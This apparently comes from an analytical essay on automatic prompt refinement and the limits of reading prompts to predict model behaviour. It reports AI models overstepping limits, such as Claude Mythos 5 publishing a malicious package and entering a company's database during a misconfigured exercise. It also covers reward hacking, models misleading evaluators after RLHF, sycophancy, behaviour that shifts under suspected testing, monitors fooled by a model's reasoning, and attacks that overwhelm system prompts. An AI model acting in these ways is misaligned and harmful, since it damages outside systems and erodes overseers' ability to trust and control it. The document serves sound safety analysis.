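A prompt shows what the loop changed, but not any bad habits the target model had before the loop began. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the instructions asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before optimization it often wrote no criticism at all. The model was already hacking, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to hack. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Outside an experiment, nobody may know which habits to correct for. For example, the forum's target model may already be lenient towards polite insults, and the prompt would not show it.

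The loop may also miss strategies that training finds. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies are hard to put into words, and that GEPA makes a few large changes while training makes many small ones. They narrowed the gap with a *teacher model* they had already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The writer model saw examples of the teacher's outputs and tried to describe what made them successful. This helped even when the writer model couldn't see the teacher's reasoning, so it might also work for teachers whose reasoning is missing or unreadable.

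The remaining gap is a smaller drawback here because these rewards encouraged hacking, so a prompt that earns less reward may hack less. On a task with a sound reward, the gap would be a real drawback, and a developer who retrains the model to close it loses the readable record. The teacher can then help explain part of what the model learned in training, but anything the writer model fails to put into words stays in the weights.

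### Whether revisions work for the reasons given

Reading a prompt helps predict behaviour only if its sentences do roughly what they appear to do. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this for methods like ProTeGi and TextGrad. If the explanations behind these methods' revisions caused the improvement, false explanations should do harm. So the researchers gave the program wrong answers labelled as correct and let it optimize prompts to match them. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and three sets of problems: expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations.

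The false answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three. Giving no answers significantly reduced accuracy only on the logic puzzles, and only when the program adopted each revision without testing it. Melcer and colleagues think that revisions mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep the answer short enough to finish, and rarely contain a lesson from a particular question. Results varied a lot between runs. Even the tests with 30 runs per condition had only about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so false answers may do some harm that the experiment missed.

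One of their prompts did unusually well on the logic puzzles, in which the model must decide whether each of three characters is telling the truth. The prompt has about 80 lines in eight sections. The researchers tested it with each section removed in turn, then tested each section on its own, and found that the third section made the difference. That section tells the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". In fact "unknown" is sometimes correct, but the model gave that answer far too often, so the false rule raised its score.

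The rule came from a judge model's mistake. The judge had marked an answer of "unknown" as wrong and labeled all three characters truthful, although one character's status couldn't be determined. The writer model turned that verdict into a general rule. When the writer model was given the true answers instead, it usually wrote softer and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. The target model often followed that advice only partly and scored lower.

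This case counts both for and against Biddulph and Carroll's view. The rule was there to read, and someone who knew the puzzles would have recognized it as false. But without the section-by-section tests, a reader couldn't have known that this section mattered and that the long, sensible instructions around it mostly didn't. A good editor would have corrected the error, and would probably have lowered the score without understanding why.

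### Predicting the effect of a revision

Some systems test predictions of this kind directly. They revise a *harness* (the prompt, tools and other software around a model), and the writer model has to name in advance the tasks that each revision will fix. In one case from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), the diagnosis was that a coding agent spoiled correct repairs by also editing the test files. The revision raised the score from 10.0 to 62.5, but only one of the five predicted fixes occurred.

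In notes included in *VERSE* (2026), predictions about revisions that nobody had yet tried were correct between 0% and 16% of the time. According to the same notes, about half of the changes seen in a single run disappeared when the task ran again, so some of the failed predictions may reflect noisy scores more than bad judgment. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, are more positive. They found that their system reliably predicted fixes but failed to predict regressions, which are the more dangerous surprises for a prompt already in use.

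Models made all of these predictions, and a moderator who knows the forum might do better. The moderator would also be predicting the effect on a simpler task, with only two possible verdicts. But a person who only reads a prompt has less information than the writer models, which had detailed records of earlier failures.

Knowing what kind of revision it is may not help much either. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 revisions made by one optimizer. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning had accuracy gains 6.2 points higher than other revisions. On commonsense questions, their gains were 1.9 points lower. Revisions with redundant information had gains 6.0 points lower on the step-by-step tasks and 3.2 points higher on the commonsense questions. This is weak evidence,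 because Gong and Wen observed revisions that optimizers had chosen and didn't assign them at random. Only the two results for step-by-step tasks remained statistically significant after correction for the 60 comparisons.

### Prompts whose wording hides their effect

Suppose a reviewer rejects every prompt that openly asks for something unwanted, and the loop keeps searching among the rest. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this, with a list of forbidden words in place of the reviewer. A writer model produced readable prompts with no apparent connection to the task, often in the style of a secret ritual or a night watchman's log. A program discarded any prompt with a forbidden word, scored the others, and sent the best five back to the writer model for variations. After three such rounds, the researchers tested the highest-scoring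 prompt on new questions.

The results for the largest target model, Qwen3.5-27B, on graduate-level science questions were:

| Goal | Ordinary prompt | Unrelated prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Answer incorrectly | 71.1% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| Always choose option A | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

The ordinary prompt is the best of several standard prompts for the first goal and a direct command for the other two. The unrelated prompts did better than a plain order to always pick the first answer, although they didn't contain that order.

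The unrelated prompt did much worse than the direct command when the goal was an answer below 10 on school mathematics problems (18.3% success against 78.0%), so harder goals may have to appear in the text. The unrelated prompts may also have improved accuracy mainly by helping the model finish with a usable answer, since the ordinary prompts scored only 47% to 83% on those problems, which is low for a model of this size. And the prompts for option A weren't entirely free of hints. The writer model's instructions suggested phrases like "the initial path is the only path", which a suspicious reader might question in an exam prompt.

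A reader would have more trouble seeing how specific a prompt's effects are. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on school mathematics with a prompt that Batorski and colleagues found for that subject, but 14.2% with one found for medical questions. Neither prompt mentions mathematics or medicine, so a reader could tell them apart only by testing them.

Nonsense prompts are a more extreme case. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for unreadable strings that had the same effect as ordinary prompts. They sampled many outputs from each ordinary prompt, then changed a string one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, keeping each change that made those outputs more likely. Strings found using one model, Vicuna, often worked on others. On every other model they tested except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of 100 such strings led to responses that GPT-4 gave its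 top rating for answering the original prompt.

These strings pose little danger because a reviewer can reject anything unreadable. According to *Intriguing properties of language models*, a later summary of this research, they consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and a simple classifier can recognize them from the model's internal activity. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect a loop like GEPA to produce them unless someone trains the writer model to. But the strings show that two texts can look completely different to a person and still lead a model to behave in nearly the same way. Batorski and colleagues' readable prompts are more worrying, because a reviewer can understand every word and miss the effect.

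### Limits on the text and limits on behaviour

A team that worries about hidden effects might restrict how much each revision can change. Wahi distinguishes *artifact constraints*, which limit the text (for example, how many words or examples a revision may add), from *behavioural constraints*, which limit how much the target model's outputs may change. Artifact constraints are much easier to enforce, but a one-line instruction can change behaviour far more than a long addition.

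Let P(y | p, x) be the probability that the target model produces output y when it receives prompt p and input x. Wahi measures the change in behaviour from an old prompt p₀ to a new prompt p as

d(p, p₀) = E[ Σ P(y | p, x) · log( P(y | p, x) / P(y | p₀, x) ) ]

The sum over all possible outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the two prompts lead to the same probabilities for every output. E averages the sum over inputs.

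Suppose the forum's target model hides comments of a certain kind 90% of the time, and a revision that adds the single word "not" reduces this to 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence for such a comment is

0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

Another revision adds a full page of advice and moves the rate from 90% to 88%, which gives a divergence of about 0.002. A limit of 20 added words would allow the first revision and block the second.

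A behavioural limit ranks this pair correctly, but it can understate rare effects. If the added word affects only one comment in a thousand, its average divergence is 1.76/1000, or slightly less than 0.002, and the harmless page of advice looks like the bigger change. The team also has to estimate the divergence from sample inputs, which may not include the affected comment.

Reading the prompt is still useful for finding faults visible in the text itself, such as the copied examples that Wahi mentions. A person can find these in minutes, and a test of outputs could easily miss an instruction that takes effect only when a rare word appears. A team that can do both checks should, because they catch different faults.

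### When the writer model is trained too

So far the writer models have been general-purpose models that write ordinary English by default. Biddulph and Carroll suggest training the writer model itself as one way to close the gap between the method and reinforcement learning. The method could then lose its main advantage if the best-performing prompts turned out to be unreadable.

An earlier paper, *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used reinforcement learning to find prompts for much older models such as GPT-2, and many of the prompts were gibberish. Those for sorting news stories were just two tokens long. Like the nonsense strings, the prompts kept some of their effect on other models. The paper proposed restricting the search to likely word sequences if people wanted fluent prompts, which suggests that searching for performance alone didn't produce them.

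Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) got a different result in *RLPE*, which trained a small writer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with GRPO. In each attempt, the writer read ten of the target model's answers, marked right or wrong, and wrote a prompt. Its reward was the target model's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions. Nothing in the reward favoured readable prompts. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which might have kept the prompts close to normal English.

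On a collection of puzzles, the trained writer model's prompts raised the target model's accuracy by 16.8 points to 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for prompts by Claude Opus 5. Its prompts also scored highest on a set of very hard reasoning problems, with 27.5% against 23.0% and 22.2%. On planning problems, however, they scored 46.6%, compared with 58.1% for prompts by Claude Opus 5.

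The example prompt that Singhal and colleagues print in full is plain English. It calls the target model "an Advanced Reasoning Engine" and forbids guessing, along with words like "probably" and "maybe". It requires every step of a calculation to be shown and a check before the answer, and its list of rules ends with "Assume every problem is solvable." This last rule is close to the false rule that Melcer and colleagues found, and it comes from training on the same family of hard problems. A reviewer can see the risk of using the prompt outside a benchmark, where a target model barred from writing "probably" will sound certain when it shouldn't.

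The prompt probably stayed readable because the writer model was already fluent in English, its instructions told it to write prompts as an expert engineer would, and training lasted only 50 steps. Longer training could produce less readable prompts. One printed example from a short run is encouraging but weak evidence for a safety argument.

The training also didn't reward the writer model for hiding anything, because the reward came from a program that checked answers and no one rejected prompts for their wording. The forum's moderator does reject prompts that look bad. If those rejections are fed back to the writer model or used to train it, the loop will favour prompts that pass inspection. Some of them may pass because the unwanted instruction has turned into something like the jargon line. Batorski and colleagues used a word list and three rounds of variations to find such prompts.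 A moderator who wants to keep relying on the text should therefore check the final prompt separately and keep that verdict out of the feedback the writer model learns from.

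## The view that no prompt can bind the target model

Even after the moderator finds nothing wrong with the final prompt and puts it to use, the target model still selects tokens partly at random. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the standard formula never makes any of those probabilities exactly zero. A prompt changes the probabilities but doesn't rule out any token. On the fifth view, refinement can therefore make an unwanted behaviour rare but can't exclude it.

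This argument is weak on its own. An output with a probability of one in a trillion trillion will never appear in practice, and many systems discard the least likely tokens anyway. The argument holds only if some inputs can make the rare behaviour common again. The sanitized prompts are tentative evidence that they can, since a few harmless-looking words left in them were enough to keep some hacking going.

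### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a formal reason. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good parts would give it, and α is the weight of the bad part before any input. The parts can stand for different kinds of writing in the training data and don't have to be separate pieces of the network.

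Reading a text s changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad part will produce the next sentence become

[α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a hostile input is 20 times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one:

| Hostile sentences read | Odds of the bad part | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
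| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% |

A system prompt shifts the odds the other way. If each of its sentences is 20 times as likely to come from the good part as from the bad part, three sentences divide the odds by 8,000, and an attacker needs three more hostile sentences to restore them.

The theorem makes this general. Give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and suppose the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ. For any small ε, there is then an input that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

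(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β is the minimum average amount that a sentence from the bad part adds to the log odds. In the example, β is log 20, or about 3, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives 5.8 sentences. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 2.3 sentences.

A second theorem covers a fixed prompt placed before every input, which is what the refinement loop produces for the forum. The length of the hostile input needed to overcome the prompt grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, so no finite prompt makes the attack impossible. Wolf and colleagues estimate that each protective sentence adds between 1.5 and 3 hostile ones to the formula for the attack's length.

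### What the theorem depends on

Describing the model as a mixture assumes very little, since one can always sort a model's sources of text into two groups. The stronger assumptions concern the bad part. It must stay bad whatever text comes before it. It must also remain distinguishable from the good part, which means that further hostile sentences must keep adding evidence for the bad part however long the input already is. Otherwise, the odds might level off before the bad part dominates.

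The theorem also requires α to be above zero. It wouldn't apply if training had removed a behaviour completely, although nobody knows how to confirm that training has done so. The theorem shows only that a suitable input exists, not how often users will send one or whether it will fit in the model's context window.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its writing as the hostile input. The original model began to behave badly after a few sentences of this input, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in the version without alignment training. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

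Developers have since trained models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from documents or tools. This may undermine the proof's assumption of distinguishability, though it doesn't refute the proof itself. If a model treats a user's text purely as material to work on, hostile sentences there reveal little about which part will write the reply. β for such text would be close to zero, so the formula would give an enormous length. How close current models come to this would have to be measured on those models, because it can't be inferred from estimates made on Llama 2.

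### Align-Pro and the comparison with fine-tuning

Wolf and colleagues consider the worst possible input. In *Align-Pro*, Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) study how much worse, on average, a frozen target model does than one whose weights developers have adjusted by further training (fine-tuning). In their set-up, a trained writer model rewrites each user's request and the target model answers the rewritten version, whereas the forum's loop produces a single prompt for all comments.

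Suppose a request can be rewritten in three ways, and the target model's answers to these rewrites earn average rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 when judged against the original request. No writer model can average more than 0.7, because it can only choose among things the target model already does. If fine-tuning the target model would reach 0.9, rewriting the prompt falls short by at least 0.2.

Trivedi and colleagues also penalize the writer model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal writer then picks each rewrite with a probability proportional to

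ρ₀(x′|x) · exp(R(x, x′)/λ)

where ρ₀ is the probability that the starting writer would pick it and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the three rewrites start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the ideal writer picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, for an average reward of 0.66.

Their main theorem limits the shortfall:

J* − J ≤ r·D₁ + r·D₂ − λK

J* is the average reward after ideal fine-tuning, J is the average reward with the ideal writer and the frozen target, and r is the largest possible reward. D₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the fine-tuned and frozen models give to the same set of answers. D₂ is the same measure applied to the frozen model's answers to the original requests and its answers to the starting writer's rewrites. K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the ideal writer from the starting one.

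With r = 1, D₁ = 0.3 and D₂ = 0.1, the example gives K ≈ 0.27 and a limit of about 0.37, compared with an actual shortfall of 0.24. No writer model can reduce D₁, which depends only on the target model and on what fine-tuning would change.

This is less damaging to prompt refinement than it may sound, because the theorem only puts an upper limit on the shortfall, which doesn't establish that any shortfall exists. Trivedi and colleagues leave a lower limit to future work. The upper limit is also loosest when λ is close to zero, even though the writer is then free to choose the best rewrite every time.

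The result assumes that a reward learned from people's choices, under the same model of preferences that APOHF uses, captures what they want. It also assumes an ideal writer, which real training may not produce. The result concerns averages, so a system that gave one disastrous answer in a million would still score very well if the rest were excellent.

In the experiments, small writer models rewrote requests for target models with seven or eight billion weights. GPT-4 compared 100 answers to the rewritten requests with answers to the originals for each of 12 combinations of models and data. The rewrites won in 11 combinations, by scores from 46–37 to 67–23, and tied in the other. This shows that rewriting helped, although the narrowest win could easily be chance.

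### Many rules at once

Neither theorem shows how often current models disobey a plain instruction. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 rules at a time and used a program to check every rule. The strongest model followed all the rules less than half the time once it was given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Multiplication explains much of this. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all seven 48% of the time.

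In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no response followed all of them, even from Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Changing the format of the list didn't help. At 160 rules, moving them from the user's message to the system prompt led some models to follow more of them and others to follow fewer.

Few people would write 80 rules for a forum filter, and a response that breaks one of 80 may still be useful. But a refinement loop tends to add a sentence for each complaint. The forum's prompt grew from two sentences to four in a single revision, so over many rounds the added rules can make the target model follow the earlier ones less reliably.

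A judge model may miss broken rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier tests, including one with ten rules per request. In that test, a judge model rated 65.7% of answers as following all ten rules, while a program counted only 21.3%.

### Long conversations

The forum's filter handles each comment separately, but a chatbot has to keep following its instructions as the conversation grows. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, with style and format rules taken from real users' requests. A model succeeded on a turn if it followed every rule in force at that point. The average drops in accuracy from the first turn to the last were:

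| Rules | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best of the 11 models, but it is a light model and the other ten were open-weight, so the strongest current models would probably follow the rules more reliably. The users also gave the rules in their own messages, not in a system prompt. Even so, a reviewer who approves a chatbot's first replies has tested it when it is most likely to follow instructions. When a new rule replaced an old one, accuracy returned to its original level, which suggests that recent instructions have more influence than earlier ones.

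### Requests that conflict with the prompt

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests whether models follow the system prompt when a user asks for something it forbids, such as saying a banned word. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these cases on average, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. In control cases without a conflict, models complied 96.6% of the time.

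The system prompt's wording made a large difference. When directly asked to break a rule, models followed the rule 78.3% of the time on average if the prompt only stated it, and 93.2% if the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. GPT 5.4 reached 100% with the second prompt. The average dropped to 85.0% with an even stricter prompt that also prescribed the exact refusal, partly because a model then had to follow both instructions to pass.

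A writer model could add such a sentence, but in a loop that uses only ordinary inputs, no one tries to override the prompt, so no feedback shows that the sentence is missing.

Another problem is that the forum's comments can themselves contain instructions. McCauley and colleagues tested something similar by placing instructions in the output of tools, such as a web page the model had to summarize. Models resisted these instructions 69.6% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them, while Grok 4.20, which had followed the system prompt over users in 92.7% of cases, resisted only 61.2%. A model that follows its prompt when users contradict it may therefore still obey instructions in the text it is supposed to classify.

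Other tests also found large differences between models. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. When users contradicted the system prompt, compliance collapsed in the open-weight models but stayed stable in the best proprietary ones. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that some of the eight models it tested favoured the user over the system prompt. A prompt that is fairly dependable with one target model can therefore be nearly useless with another.

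A stricter prompt may also just replace one kind of mistake with another. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), system prompts affect a model's general tendency to respond one way more than its ability to tell cases apart. On the forum, the model would then hide more fair complaints as well as more insults.

### Behaviour under test and in use

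All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it identifies the situation as a test. If it doesn't, users get different behaviour from what the reviewer approved.

Suppose a target model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases it treats as tests and 5% of cases it treats as real. If it treats 90% of the reviewer's inputs as tests, the reviewer will see misbehaviour in about 0.6% of outputs. If it treats only 5% of real inputs as tests, users will see misbehaviour in about 4.8% of outputs, roughly eight times the reviewer's rate. Reviewing more outputs of the same kind would only make the 0.6% estimate more precise.

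The best remedy for the forum is to review real comments in exactly the format the filter will receive, so that the model has little to distinguish testing from actual use. Comments that another model invents to expose failures help find mistakes, but they may look more like a test.

Recent evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour comes from much riskier work. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) ran each of several models through 150 simulated hacking exercises that had no solution within the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did this only when they had said that the environment was simulated.

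Here the models behaved worse when they believed the environment was simulated, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. The models' belief was correct, and the program running the exercises was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in ordinary use. But they suggest that a developer can't assume a model will behave elsewhere as it does in a simulation.

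### When the prompt is wrong about the situation

Anthropic built those simulations after four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In each, a model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find a secret on a target machine. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to touch.

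In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that all this was part of a simulation.

Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but by September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

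Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the model said more often that the target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but it went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated that a host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead.

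Reminders about permission had a strong but short-lived effect. A message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task stopped it immediately in 90% of replays when the message came last, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, the model never stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7, which caused another of the incidents, identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, 23% of those with a notice forbidding access, and none of those with a firmer note from the operator.

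The original prompts in these cases didn't prohibit attacking any particular systems, so the cases don't show that models ignore clear prohibitions. They show a different weakness in relying on a prompt. A reviewer could have found the sentence about the internet sensible and approved it, because the mistake was in the network settings, not the text. The models then kept acting on this false description even after the evidence suggested it was wrong.

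Correcting that sentence might not have been enough. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorized actions.

### Combining the prompt with other controls

Defenders of prompt refinement can accept nearly all of this and still use the method. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed the system prompt almost every time when nobody contradicted it. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was the most capable model tested and lost the most when the researchers removed its system prompt. Serious failures can also be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four.

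Whether a rare failure is tolerable depends on how much harm it does. If the forum's filter wrongly hides one comment in a hundred, the moderator can restore those that members complain about. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for a model that could delete accounts or attack other computers.

Where disobeying a prompt would do serious harm, developers can also change the model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training on 9,544 cases in which a user's instruction clashed with the system prompt. This raised two small models' resistance to such conflicts by 18.0 and 10.5 points. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises about respecting limits showed less of the biased reasoning. Such training makes prompts more effective but doesn't guarantee that the model will obey them, and a forum that rents its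 target model can't train it this way.

Checks on outputs help most if they can block an output entirely. Wolf and colleagues show that generating several answers and keeping the best gives little extra protection. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 would add just one hostile sentence to the total. Their theorem doesn't cover a check that can reject all 20.

Such a check can fail for the same reason the model does. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. Another monitor, which approves or blocks each action in advance, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in a different incident.

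Limits on what the model can do are more dependable, because they hold whether or not it follows its prompt. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The forum can set a similar limit by running the target model without tools and having an ordinary program accept only the word "Hide" or "Show". The worst result of a hostile comment is then a wrong verdict on that comment.

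## Whether reviewers can tell good outputs from outputs that look good

A wrong verdict on one comment does little harm if the moderator notices it. If the moderator approves it, the loop keeps the prompt that produced it, possibly in place of a better one.

Every version of the procedure selects for approval, either from a reviewer or from a judge model tuned to agree with one. Approval matches quality only where the reviewer can see the errors. If reviewers see nearly all of them, the first three views differ mainly on how to use the reviewer's time. If reviewers miss many, none of their choices, critiques or labels will reflect the missed errors, and reading the prompt becomes more valuable as a separate check.

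Suppose the forum's moderator tests two prompts on the same 200 comments:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| Errors the moderator notices | 20 | 10 |
| Error rate the moderator sees | 10% | 5% |

Prompt A hides harsh remarks about the budget, and anyone can see that hiding them is wrong. Prompt B correctly shows those remarks, but it also shows insults that refer to old quarrels the moderator doesn't know about. The moderator keeps prompt B, although it makes 50% more errors than prompt A.

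If e is a prompt's true error rate and d is the share of its errors that the reviewer notices, the reviewer sees an error rate of e × d. A revision can therefore win by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice. Testing more comments would only confirm the misleading 5%, and further rounds of revision can make things worse. Once the writer model has fixed the ten errors the moderator complained about, prompt B still gets 20 comments wrong but appears perfect.

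### How much reviewers miss

The detection rate in this example is realistic for some tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks shown on screen. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

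Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they are would catch few of these mistakes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time making the fix.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers will become less alert as a prompt improves, because they will see longer runs of correct outputs.

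### Training a model for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether optimizing for approval makes errors harder to see. They trained the weights of small models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The training reward came from a model that imitated human judgments of either general chat or this task. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code. Because students in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, training rewarded the model for passing the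 two simplest tests for each problem.

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' actual accuracy, but afterward they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

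The story results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance to learn to give correct ones. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on other details of the set-up.

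The critics corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result has held up better. Training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. That is a fair point about reviewers who approve summaries without opening the originals, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model being trained.

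Other work supports the general concern, which Chandna and colleagues don't dispute. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. Williams and Carroll trained models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with everyone else, so a reviewer outside that 2% would have seen nothing wrong.

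### From weights to prompts

All three experiments changed the model's weights. Prompt refinement leaves them fixed, so it should be less prone to this problem in some respects. Training makes many small adjustments, each of which can strengthen a trick, while a person can judge only a limited number of candidate prompts. The target model also can't become better at arguing than it already is.

But current target models argue far better than the small models Wen and colleagues trained, so a prompt may only have to ask for a persuasive answer. The writer model also reads the reviewer's critiques, which show what the reviewer notices. The sycophancy prompt in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments shows that such a strategy can fit in a page of text. Even if no prompt contains such a strategy, the loop can end up with the wrong forum prompt as long as some candidates produce errors that are harder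 to see.

The user studies of prompt refinement don't show how often reviewers approve outputs that only look good. Lee and Kahng, like Wang and colleagues, compared the target model's answers with the participants' own labels, so an error that a participant couldn't recognize counted as a correct answer. A direct test would follow Wen and colleagues' design and compare reviewers' approvals with independently checked answers before and after refinement.

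### Approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how approval misled the company about a model the public was already using. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' reaction. It later called this the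 wrong decision.

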